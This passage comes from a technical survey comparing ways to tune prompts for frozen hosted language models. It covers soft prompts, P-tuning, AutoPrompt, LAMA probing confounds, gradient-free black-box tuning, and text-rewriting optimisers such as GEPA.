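The equations apply within a single layer. The next layer receives the altered vectors, so its attention can change, although less freely than under fine-tuning. This may resolve an apparent conflict with *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), which reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models but still performed badly. The paper questions whether fixed attention explains prefix-tuning's poor results.

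The vectors' capacity isn't the obstacle either. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, changing a one-token prompt can produce at most $V$ different texts. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which changing one vector can produce all $V^N$ possible texts of $N$ tokens. In a real model, LLaMA-7B, the 32,000 possible one-token prompts led to 24,426 different continuations, while an incomplete search over single vectors found 46,812. Unlike ordinary pretrained models, the constructed transformer uses the vector as a lookup table and reads the answer from it, so it needs no new attention patterns.

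In a later paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), the same three researchers proved that a single attention head with the right weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given a long enough prefix. For an error of $\epsilon$ on an $m$-dimensional sphere, they show that a length of this order is sufficient:

$$N = O\big(\epsilon^{-10-14m-4m^2}\big)$$

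The proof requires $m$ to be at least 8, and at $m = 8$, halving the error multiplies this length by $2^{378}$. Much shorter prefixes might be enough, but nobody has shown this. The researchers also extend the proof to functions of whole texts, using weights they consider highly unlikely to arise from training on real data. A developer can therefore infer little from the theorem about what they could achieve with any particular hosted model.

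Two other papers find limits that a longer prompt can't remove. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two training examples that share a token and proves, under certain assumptions about the weights, that no prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer get both right. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities learned from its training data and updates them as it processes input. A prompt works like evidence about which task to perform. It can make a task covered by those initial probabilities nearly certain, but some target tasks require changing the weights.

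Much of this theory concerns prefixes at every layer. It also applies to input prompts in GPT-style models, because a prefix can imitate any soft prompt by copying the vectors that the model would compute from that prompt at each layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that this argument fails for bidirectional encoders with two or more layers, such as BERT and the encoder in T5. In these encoders, the prompt positions also attend to the text, so their deeper vectors change with each example and a fixed prefix can't copy them. Lester and colleagues saw this ability to adapt to the text as an advantage of their method. Beyond the first layer, the limits on prefixes therefore don't automatically apply to their T5 results.

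### How much text one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of real pretrained models. They used the prompt tuning procedure but trained a separate vector for each text, to make the frozen model reproduce that text word for word. The table shows the longest texts that one vector could hold.

| Model | Passages from books | Random words |
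|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens |

Random words are harder because the model can't predict them from context. Fan fiction published after the models' training gave the same results as the books, so memorisation doesn't explain the figures. The test was somewhat lenient because it counted a text as recovered if the model predicted over 99% of its tokens correctly. The model was also always given the correct earlier tokens, so one mistake could not lead to others.

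Even these figures are well below the theoretical limit. A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can specify at most

$$L \le \frac{d \cdot b}{\log_2 V}$$

tokens, which for Llama-3.1-8B is about 3,860. On book passages, the vector let the model predict 1,094 more tokens correctly than it could without help, or 28% of the limit.

Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that 128 vectors could hold all of *The Hobbit* in Llama-3.1-8B. This casts doubt on the idea that soft prompts resist overfitting because they are small, since a 100-vector prompt for a large model may well have room to memorise a small training set. High capacity doesn't guarantee a useful prompt, though, because storing a text is different from steering a model on new inputs.

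When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same text from different random starts, the results were often no more alike than vectors for unrelated texts. The straight line between two working vectors always included points that gave errors. If prompts for tasks behave in the same way, taking a vote over the outputs of several good prompts, as Lester and colleagues did, is a better way to combine them than averaging their vectors.

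## The three methods compared on requirements and results

### One gradient and three different updates

All three methods start a training step with the same numbers from the host, the gradient of the loss at the prompt's positions. A toy model with a single prompt vector $(a, b)$ is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it gives the right label a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 2a - b - 0.6\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

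The prompt starts at $(0, 0)$, where $z$ is 0, $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - 1 = -0.5$, and the slopes of $z$ at this point are 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. Multiplying the loss slope by each slope of $z$ gives the gradient that the host returns, $(-1, 0.5)$. The loss therefore falls if $a$ goes up or $b$ goes down.

Prompt tuning moves the prompt directly opposite to the gradient. With a step size of 0.3, the prompt reaches $(0.3, -0.15)$ and the loss drops to 0.409.

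P-tuning passes the gradient on to its encoder. A real encoder is an LSTM with a small network on top, but a very simple stand-in is enough here:

$$(a, b) = (t_1 + t_2,\; t_2)$$

Training starts at $t = (0, 0)$, which gives the same prompt as before. Changing $t_1$ affects only $a$, so its slope is −1. Changing $t_2$ affects both coordinates, so its slope is $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. The same step size moves $t$ to $(0.3, 0.15)$. The encoder turns this into the prompt $(0.45, 0.15)$, which has a loss of 0.432. The coordinate $b$ increased even though the host's gradient for $b$ is positive, because raising $t_2$ lowers the loss more through $a$ than it raises it through $b$. Another encoder might have given a better first step than prompt tuning's.

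AutoPrompt can't use either of these vectors, because its prompt must consist of real words. Suppose the vocabulary has three words. AutoPrompt scores each one by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient of the log-probability, which is $(1, -0.5)$. Subtracting the score from 0.693 gives the straight-line approximation of the loss.

| Word | Embedding | Score | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
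|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.307 | 0.220 |
| B | (1, −2) | 2 | −1.307 | 0.313 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −1.25 | 1.943 | 3.288 |

Two of the predictions are impossible, since a loss can't be negative. B gets the highest score partly because its embedding is far from the starting point, and the approximation is less accurate farther from that point. When AutoPrompt tries the candidates in the model, A does better than B, so a search that kept only the top-scoring word would have missed A.

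After one step, AutoPrompt is well ahead, because swapping a word can move the prompt much further than a small gradient step. After that, no other swap lowers its loss. Prompt tuning overtakes it on the fifth step, with a loss of 0.211, and keeps improving towards the best vector, near $(1.67, -0.83)$, where the loss is 0.117. None of the three words gets close to that. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and AutoPrompt chooses words for several positions, so the gap could be much smaller in practice, though only experiments can show how large it is.

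### What each method needs from a host

| | AutoPrompt | P-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vector input during training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding table | Yes, unless the host scores the words | No | Only for starting from real words |
| Extra forward passes per step | One per candidate word | None | None |
| Work on the developer's machine | Scoring and choosing words | Encoder and optimiser | Optimiser |
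| Vector input when using the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finished prompt | Text | Vectors for one model | Vectors for one model |

AutoPrompt requires the embedding table, which is awkward for a host to share. In BERT the same table also serves as the output matrix $W$, so sharing it would also give away the last layer. The host could instead compute the scores itself and return a short list of words.

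AutoPrompt produces a text prompt, so a developer could run the search on a host that returns gradients and then use the prompt on one that doesn't. The prompt might not work there, though. Shin and colleagues point out that the same phrasing may not suit every model, and they searched separately for BERT and RoBERTa.

Soft prompts lack even this chance of moving to another host. Their vectors must have the right length for the model, and their effect depends on how its layers process them. If the host replaces the model, the developer may have to train the prompt again.

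Training vectors can take little computation and data transfer for both the host and the user. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained prompts for BERT-base on LAMA with 800 examples per relation, using batches of 16 and ten passes through the examples, or 500 steps. With five vectors of 768 numbers at 32-bit precision, a gradient interface would carry about 8 MB in each direction for one relation. They also ran AutoPrompt for 1,000 iterations per relation. Even with only ten candidates per iteration and batches of the same size, this would take about twelve times as much of the host's computation as training the vectors.

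### AutoPrompt and trained vectors on LAMA

LAMA is the only test with published frozen-model scores for both AutoPrompt and P-tuning. The table shows both methods' scores as reported in *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), with one correction. The shared-vocabulary set leaves out facts whose answers are missing from GPT-2's vocabulary.

| Model and test set | AutoPrompt | P-tuning |
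|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, full set | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| BERT-base, shared vocabulary | 45.2 | 52.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, shared vocabulary | 40.0 | 53.5 |

The correction in the last row concerns AutoPrompt's score of 40.0, which the P-tuning paper lists under RoBERTa-base, next to P-tuning's 49.3 for that model. Shin and colleagues got that score with RoBERTa-large, for which P-tuning scored 53.5. P-tuning's lead therefore looks like about 9 points when it should be 13.5.

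The AutoPrompt figures match those in Shin and colleagues' own paper, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the search. Belanec and colleagues say this practice is common in papers on soft prompts, and they criticise it because small differences in set-up can distort the comparison. Zhong and colleagues found evidence of such a difference when they tested AutoPrompt's published five-token prompts and got 42.2, compared with the 42.9 that Shin and colleagues had reported. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the two teams used slightly different vocabularies.

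P-tuning placed nine vectors in three groups around the subject, while AutoPrompt placed five or seven tokens after the subject. The number of tokens probably mattered little, since AutoPrompt's score rose by only 0.4 points when it went from five tokens to seven.

Zhong and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. Their method, OptiPrompt, trains the vectors directly, without an encoder, so it differs from prompt tuning only in its name and where the vectors go. It puts them between the subject and the blank, where AutoPrompt puts its trigger tokens. Zhong and colleagues trained OptiPrompt on the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected for AutoPrompt.

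The table separates the results by type of relation. In a one-to-one relation, such as *capital of*, each answer belongs to one subject. In a many-to-one relation, such as *place of birth*, many subjects share an answer. In a many-to-many relation, such as *shares border with*, a subject can also have several answers.

| Prompt for BERT-base | All | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
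| Handwritten | 31.1 | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 |
| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 42.2 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 |
| 5 vectors, random start | 47.6 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 39.4 |
| 10 vectors, random start | 48.1 | 60.7 | 53.2 | 39.2 |
| Vectors started from the handwritten prompt | 48.6 | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 |

With five positions each, vectors beat words by 5.4 points, which is probably the best estimate of how much AutoPrompt loses on BERT-base by using only real words. P-tuning scores 48.3 with nine vectors, almost the same as the 48.1 for ten vectors trained directly. These figures come from different papers, but comparing them shows no sign that P-tuning's encoder helped.

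On one-to-one relations, by contrast, the handwritten prompt beat every trained one. The category contains only two relations, *capital* and *capital of*, so it has little effect on the overall score. Zhong and colleagues guess that very few prompts bring out these relations well and that those prompts are hard to find by search. Another possible reason is that training facts don't help with guessing other capitals. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France only rules out Paris for other countries.

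### How much of the gain comes from the training facts

Petroni and colleagues treated a LAMA score as a lower bound on what a model knows. This is sound for a handwritten prompt, because the prompt was not trained on any of the facts. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a trained prompt, whose training examples are facts about the same relation.

Researchers had assumed that this was harmless as long as no fact appeared in both training and test sets. That Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues showed that the assumption is wrong. They fitted two very simple classifiers to the training facts, with no language model involved, and tested them on LAMA:

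- Always giving the most common training answer for the relation scored 17.3.
- A Naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6.

In some LAMA relations, one answer is correct for most examples. It is Antarctica for 72% of the *continent* examples and French for 60% of the *native language* examples. In other relations, the subject's name suggests the answer. Naive Bayes got 62.0% on *manufacturer*, where a name like BMW M Coupe includes the maker, and 59.6% on *member of*, where "football" in the name means the answer is probably FIFA.

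These patterns exist in the data, but a prompt of five vectors might not be able to use them. To test this, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of the model's weights with random numbers, then trained prompts for the randomized model. Such a model contains no facts from pretraining, so any right answer must come from the facts used to train the prompt. The table shows four models' scores on the facts compatible with all their vocabularies.

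| Model | Handwritten | AutoPrompt | Trained vectors | Trained vectors, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 19.9 |
| BERT-large | 32.2 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 19.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.6 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 19.6 |
| ALBERT | 27.4 | 33.2 | 44.6 | 16.9 |

Trained vectors got nearly a fifth of the facts right on models with random weights and therefore no knowledge, almost always by making the model give the most common answer. AutoPrompt scored only 0.0% or 0.1% on the same models, but it can also exploit common answers. In a milder test that randomised only BERT's embeddings, it found a prompt that scored 57.5% on the *continent* relation, all by answering Antarctica.

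On ordinary BERT-base, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time, even though Shin and colleagues had banned proper nouns and known answers from the prompts. For *position held*, the prompt "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

A readable prompt can have the same effect by accident. For *position held*, BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time with the handwritten template "has the position of". Jiang and colleagues' method found a version ending in "a", which raised this to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the right answers are "bishop". Someone rewording a prompt by hand and keeping whatever scored best could easily make the same change.

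The random-model scores can't simply be subtracted from the others, because a prompt may get the same fact right by recall in one model and by guessing in another. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA's 34,039 facts into *easy* and *hard*. A fact is easy if Naive Bayes gets it right, or if BERT does after starting with random weights or random embeddings and training on the facts, and hard otherwise.

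| Prompt for BERT-base | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues, mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Trained vectors | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompt by 26.7 points on easy facts, which could have been guessed from the training data, but by only 2.4 on hard ones. When the two groups are weighted by size, easy facts account for roughly five-sixths of AutoPrompt's gain and a little under two-thirds of the gain from trained vectors.

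A single score can be misleading. On the *record label* relation, trained vectors raised the score from 9.6% to 45.5%, apparently one of their greatest successes, but one label accounts for 37.5% of the test answers. On the hard facts, the score rose only from 12.4% to 15.4%.

So the objection seriously weakens the claim that these prompts revealed large amounts of hidden knowledge, but it affects the ranking of the methods much less. Trained vectors beat AutoPrompt by 7.4 points on easy facts and by 6.3 on hard ones, so most of the advantage can't come from better guessing, at least of the kinds that the controls detect. The hard facts are only those that three particular classifiers failed to predict, and Zhong and colleagues accept that a stronger classifier might find patterns in them too.

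They did not test P-tuning, but its prompts are also trained vectors, and Liu and colleagues collected training facts using AutoPrompt's procedure, so there is good reason to think the objection applies to it too. It would also apply to MegatronLM's 41-point gain, but guessing is unlikely to explain all of that gain, because always giving the most common answer could not score that much on its own.

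Later work supports part of the original idea. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tests models with many prompts for each fact and finds that they hold more facts than the best single template reveals. A score from one wording can therefore still be too low, even if training on facts raises it. The paper also finds that instruction-tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, makes models worse at recalling facts.

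*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it, which LAMA does not. A model has *encoded* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, for example when given the original source text up to just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is worded, including in the reverse direction. By these definitions, a correct answer to one trained prompt can show that the model encoded the fact, but only if the answer wasn't a guess, and it can't show that the model knows the fact, because the prompt tests only one wording.

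Most developers don't need to settle this. If a company's complaints about billing are nearly always urgent, a prompt that picks up on that pattern does what the developer wants. It becomes a problem when later examples have a different mix, or when the rare cases matter most. For the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT predicted "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt's prompt and the trained vectors. With the handwritten prompt, it predicted "Wales", which is the right location but not a continent.

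A developer can't randomise a host's weights to repeat the control experiment, but can run the two simple classifiers in seconds on a laptop, without a language model. If the classifiers do nearly as well as the tuned prompt, the developer may not need the host.

### Comparisons outside LAMA

P-tuning and prompt tuning both have SuperGLUE scores, but these are hard to compare directly. As Lester and colleagues point out, P-tuning's scores come from models whose weights were trained along with the prompt, while prompt tuning's come from frozen models. The models also differ greatly in size. AutoPrompt has no SuperGLUE average.

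The names can also mislead. *P-Tuning v2* (2021) uses "prompt tuning" for both P-tuning and prompt tuning, on the grounds that both train input vectors for a frozen model. P-tuning kept the model frozen in its LAMA experiments but not in its SuperGLUE ones. Readers of later comparisons have to check whether the model was frozen and whether a prompt encoder was used.

The best evidence on the encoder is still Razdaibiedina and colleagues' tests on frozen T5 models, in which the LSTM performed poorly. This result contradicts a common summary of the field. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* reports that LSTM and two-layer encoders generally do better than direct training, and *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of how tuning methods affect safety and fairness, describes P-tuning as well suited to small and medium-sized models. For a developer with a small frozen model and an ordinary classification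 task, the T5 results are more relevant than P-tuning's successes on LAMA or with trained model weights.

The choice of method seems to matter less on larger models. *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning* (Su, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared prompt tuning with three methods that train values inside the network: LoRA, adapters (small added layers) and BitFit, which trains only the model's bias terms. The comparison used up to 11 tasks, with three random seeds for each. The table shows the standard deviation of the methods' average scores.

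| Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (small to large) | 5.08 | 2.65 |
| BLOOM (560 million to 7.1 billion) | 3.46 | 2.50 |
| T5 (small to XXL) | 2.75 | 1.72 |

To find out why, Su and colleagues placed the same number of trained values at random positions in the network, with several different seeds. The scores varied less on larger models, so where the trained values sit matters less as models grow. The number of values still mattered, but larger models needed fewer of them to match full fine-tuning.

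This result is encouraging for input-gradient access, which restricts the developer to tuning at the input. It is only indirect evidence about the three methods, since Su and colleagues tested neither P-tuning nor AutoPrompt. But a finished P-tuning prompt has as many values as a prompt-tuning prompt of the same length, and both enter at the input. If the difference between an input prompt and LoRA shrinks as models grow, the difference between these two prompts probably does too.

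Belanec and colleagues tested P-tuning and prompt tuning on a more recent model, a version of Llama 3 that Meta trained to follow instructions. They used 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and programming.

The training settings may explain much of prompt tuning's poor performance in these tests. To keep the comparison fair, Belanec and colleagues used the same settings for every method, including a learning rate of 0.00005, but a shared rate can suit one method much better than another. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3 for prompt tuning, which is 6,000 times higher, and Zhong and colleagues used 0.003 for their directly trained vectors. P-tuning's own LAMA experiments used 0.00001, since most of what it trains is an ordinary network. The optimisers differ too, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but the difference from Lester and colleagues' rate is too large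 to ignore.

Two other features make the results hard to apply to a new task. Each example already included a written instruction, so the trained vectors had to improve on a prompt that might already have been good enough. Belanec and colleagues also note that developers often train large models on GLUE and SuperGLUE, which supplied 15 of the 27 datasets. Prompts help less on tasks that were in a model's training data.

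Belanec and colleagues also propose a score that combines accuracy with cost. It multiplies a method's result by a penalty for each of three costs:

$$\text{PSCP} = P_t \left(1 + \frac{M_p}{C_p}\right)^{-\beta_p} \left(1 + \frac{M_f}{C_f}\right)^{-\beta_f} \left(1 + \frac{M_m}{C_m}\right)^{-\beta_m}$$

Here $P_t$ is the score on the task, $M_p$ is the number of trained values, $M_f$ is the computation needed to use the tuned model, and $M_m$ is the memory needed for training. Each $C$ is a reference amount, and each $\beta$ sets the weight of the corresponding $M$. Reducing the weight on trained values was enough to put LoRA first.

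The number of trained parameters is the wrong measure for a developer using input gradients. It would penalize P-tuning for the weights in its encoder, which add no work for the host. It would favor AutoPrompt, which trains no parameters but requires the most computation from the host because it tests candidate tokens. A more useful comparison would count the host's forward and backward passes, the data sent in each direction, and the prompt's length, which adds computation to every later query. None of these studies measures all of that or runs all three methods on the same frozen model.

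## Tuning a prompt when the host returns no gradients

If the host returns no gradients, a developer can still search for good prompt vectors by trial and error, have a language model rewrite a text prompt, tune the prompt on another model, or leave the tuning to the host. The better these substitutes work, the less a developer gains from input gradients.

Without gradients, the developer mainly loses an efficient way to find out which direction to adjust the prompt. A prompt of 50 vectors for RoBERTa-large contains 51,200 numbers. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss for all of them and takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Without it, the developer could nudge each number in turn and measure the change in loss, but estimating a single gradient this way would take 51,200 extra forward passes.

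### Black-Box Tuning

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, made the search manageable by cutting the number of directions. Earlier research had found that tuning only a few hundred numbers, spread at random across RoBERTa's weights, gives about 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They applied the same idea to the prompt:

$$P = P_0 + Az$$

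The starting prompt $P_0$ consists of the embeddings of 50 random tokens, and $A$ is a fixed random matrix. The developer searches only over $z$, which has 500 numbers.

The search uses CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm. In each round it draws 20 candidates for $z$ from a normal distribution. The host runs each resulting prompt on the training examples and returns the scores of the label words, and the developer computes the loss from them. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates and stretches it in the directions that lowered the loss. The standard budget is 8,000 queries, or 400 rounds.

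The table shows results for RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per label. The news stories in AG's News fall into four topics, and the descriptions in DBPedia fall into 14 categories.

| Method | SST-2 | AG's News | DBPedia | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 79.8 | 77.0 | 41.3 | 62.6 |
| Prompt tuning, with gradients | 68.2 | 84.8 | 87.8 | 63.5 |
| P-tuning v2, with gradients | 64.3 | 83.5 | 97.1 | 70.5 |
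| Black-Box Tuning | 89.6 | 81.5 | 87.8 | 73.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.4 | 86.4 | 98.0 | 78.9 |

Surprisingly, a search without gradients beat prompt tuning by almost ten points. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfitted the tiny training sets. On SST-2, prompt tuning did worse than the handwritten prompt alone, even though its input included that prompt's wording.

"Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service" describes its method and gradient-based prompt tuning as differing only in the optimiser, but its method also confined the search to 500 dimensions. In the paper's tests, a subspace of 1,000 dimensions sometimes generalised worse than a smaller one, so the restriction may explain part of the method's advantage. A developer with gradients could impose the same restriction. In a direct comparison of the optimisers with 64 examples per label, Adam with gradients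 converged faster on both SST-2 and AG's News. On new examples, it did slightly worse on SST-2 and better on AG's News.

Black-Box Tuning also beats full fine-tuning, according to the paper's abstract, but only when the search on the three sentence-pair tasks starts from a prompt already trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset. This raises the average to 83.9. Fine-tuning had no such head start, and training the starting prompt would probably require gradients.

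At full budget on SST-2, Black-Box Tuning processes 32 examples 8,000 times, which is 256,000 forward passes. Prompt tuning goes through the same examples 1,000 times, which takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes. But Sun and colleagues stopped runs that were no longer improving, and Black-Box Tuning finished in 10.1 minutes, compared with 15.9 for prompt tuning.

Each SST-2 query uses little traffic, sending 6 KB and receiving 0.25 KB. The upload figure seems to assume that the host stores $A$ and receives only $z$. Sending 50 full vectors instead would take about 205 KB per query, or 1.6 GB over the whole search.

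This kind of search needs many more forward passes when the training set is larger, because every query covers all the examples. With 3,000 labelled complaints, 8,000 queries would take 24 million forward passes. The developer could use small batches instead, but then a candidate might score best in a round only because its batch was easy.

### A distribution over prompts

Shen and colleagues kept the 500-dimensional search but looked for a distribution of good prompts, so that disagreement among them would show when a prediction is unreliable. Their simplest version runs CMA-ES ten times from different starting points and averages the predictions. It scored 74.4 on the same seven tasks, against 72.9 for their rerun of Black-Box Tuning. Another version searches for the mean and spread of a normal distribution of prompts. It matched Black-Box Tuning's accuracy of 72.9, but its confidence was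 closer to its accuracy, with an average gap of 0.057 instead of 0.074.

The rerun also shows how much the random matrix $A$ can affect the result on one task. When Shen and colleagues drew $A$ from a different distribution, the only change they report, Black-Box Tuning's score on DBPedia fell from 87.8 to 76.9.

They also tested a host that returns only the predicted label, which is a much weaker signal. With 32 training examples, accuracy can take only 33 values, so most small changes to a prompt don't affect it. CMA-ES often got stuck, so they used a method that starts with random prompts and keeps those with few enough errors. It makes slightly altered copies of the prompts it kept, then lowers the number of permitted errors by one and repeats.

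This scored 70.1 on average. It nearly matched the rerun of Black-Box Tuning on SST-2, at 86.5 against 86.9, but reached only 57.4 on DBPedia, which has 14 labels. Its confidence was also far less reliable, with an average gap of 0.217. A developer could still use it with hosts that no longer return token probabilities, if those hosts accept vectors.

### The 2026 proposal for vector inputs

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues at Salesforce made the case for interfaces that accept vectors as input but return no gradients. They argue that such an interface would reveal no more about the model than text prompts do, because it returns the same kind of output.

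Their practical argument concerns companies with many tasks that change often. Fine-tuning suits a few stable tasks, since every change requires another round of training, testing and deployment. Text prompts are quicker to change, but they tend to grow as developers add instructions and examples, and the host has to process the extra tokens with every query. A few dozen vectors could replace much of that text.

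The evidence comes from the Llama 3 experiment on SST-5, a task of grading film reviews on a five-point scale. Soft prompts kept improving with more data, while TextGrad's text prompts levelled off. In an example with 32 trained vectors, the words of the review attended broadly to the vectors, whereas attention to a text prompt was sparse. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that vectors control the model more directly, though attention patterns alone can't establish that.

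However, they trained those vectors with gradients, which their proposed interface would not return. They call the result a "diagnostic upper bound" and say that gradient-free methods generally do worse than gradient-based prompt tuning. The experiment therefore shows what good vectors can do, but not whether a customer could find them. The vectors' advantage also grew with the amount of data, whereas Sun and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested gradient-free search on small training sets. Nobody has yet shown that vectors found without gradients would improve with more data in the same way on SST-5.

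### Optimisers that rewrite text prompts

A prompt can still be tuned automatically when the host accepts only text. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses "gradient" as a metaphor for written criticism. The model being tuned answers a few training questions, and an evaluator checks the answers. A second, usually stronger model explains how each answer should improve, then how the prompt should change to produce better answers. A final request turns those criticisms into a new prompt. Following the criticism is not guaranteed to lower the loss, so the system keeps a new prompt only if it does better on validation examples.

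Twelve rounds of three examples each, with GPT-4o as the critic, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9% on a counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. This took only 36 training examples per task, but checking the prompt after each round on the counting task's 100 validation questions would add 1,200 queries.

GEPA uses its failures more systematically. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may contain several prompts, such as one that writes a search query and another that answers from the results:

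1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system on a small batch of examples.
2. A language model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler, and proposes a new version.
3. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

In step 1, GEPA favours prompts that have the top score on many individual validation examples, even if another prompt has a better average, because they may contain a useful idea that the other prompt lacks. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1.

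The table shows average scores on six tasks, including competition maths, following precise instructions, and answering questions that need facts from several documents. MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to train LoRA weights.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
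| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs of the system per task on Qwen3 8B, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Most of GEPA's runs only checked candidates on the validation set. The low total is impressive for a method that needs only text output, but many of the tasks suit it well. Feedback can identify which document a search missed, whereas a wrong label on a complaint gives the language model much less information.

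In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the maths collection MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, or 14 more correct answers out of 250. The new prompt told the model to write only the final answer after its reasoning, which also cut the average response time by 30%. A successor, *AdaGEPA* (2026), selects feedback more carefully. It beat standard GEPA by 7.7 points, with half as many runs, on a task of tracking what a user has asked for in a conversation.

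GEPA did less well in other tests. *p1* (2026) reports that it barely changed scores on competition maths, although it did well on instruction following. On nine reasoning tasks in *PrefPO* (2026), GEPA averaged 87.0% and TextGrad 85.0%, a much smaller gap than Agrawal and colleagues found.

*HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to tune Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for detecting false citations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on real and false citations, rose from 70.2% to 76.1%. False alarms fell by half, but the share of false citations it caught also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. The model still scored below the strongest models, which used the original prompt.

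Rewriting can also have drawbacks. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) cites earlier findings that some optimisers made prompts up to 14.7 times longer, and that a method using written criticism did not improve on the starting prompt in 6 of 10 set-ups.

### Tuning on a local model and moving the prompt

A developer with confidential data may not want to send any training examples to a host. They can instead tune the prompt on a smaller local model and then use it on the hosted one.

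PEZ tries to make soft prompts portable by training vectors and mapping them to the nearest real tokens. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *DP-OPT* that the resulting prompts transfer poorly. A prompt tuned on Vicuna-7b, an open model, lost 6.9 points on SST-2 when moved to OpenAI's DaVinci-003. The tokens made little sense as language, so they probably depended on quirks of Vicuna's embeddings.

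Prompts that Vicuna-7b wrote in plain language did much better. On TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, accuracy was 59.9% on Vicuna-7b and 70.7% on DaVinci-003. The average rise across four tasks was eight points. The prompts therefore still worked on DaVinci-003, but tuning may not have caused the rise, because DaVinci-003 is a stronger model and might have scored higher with any sensible prompt.

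Keeping the examples at home does not fully protect them. One of Vicuna's prompts for SST-2 contained three training examples copied almost word for word. DP-OPT therefore divides the data into many separate groups, has the local model propose wording from each, and combines the proposals in a vote with random noise. This provides *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one example can affect the prompt:

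$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

Here $M(D)$ is the prompt that the procedure generates from dataset $D$, $D'$ is $D$ with one example added or removed, and $E$ is any set of possible prompts. With small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, someone reading the prompt can learn very little about whether a particular complaint was in the training data. The host still sees every complaint that the developer later asks it to classify.

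Newer evidence on transfer is mixed. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues tuned entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that a prompt's advantage often disappears on another model or task. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts helped most on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they were tuned on, but handwritten prompts beat them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both algebra and science. Those tests apparently had only 36 questions each, so a few answers could change the ranking.

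### Tuning run by the host

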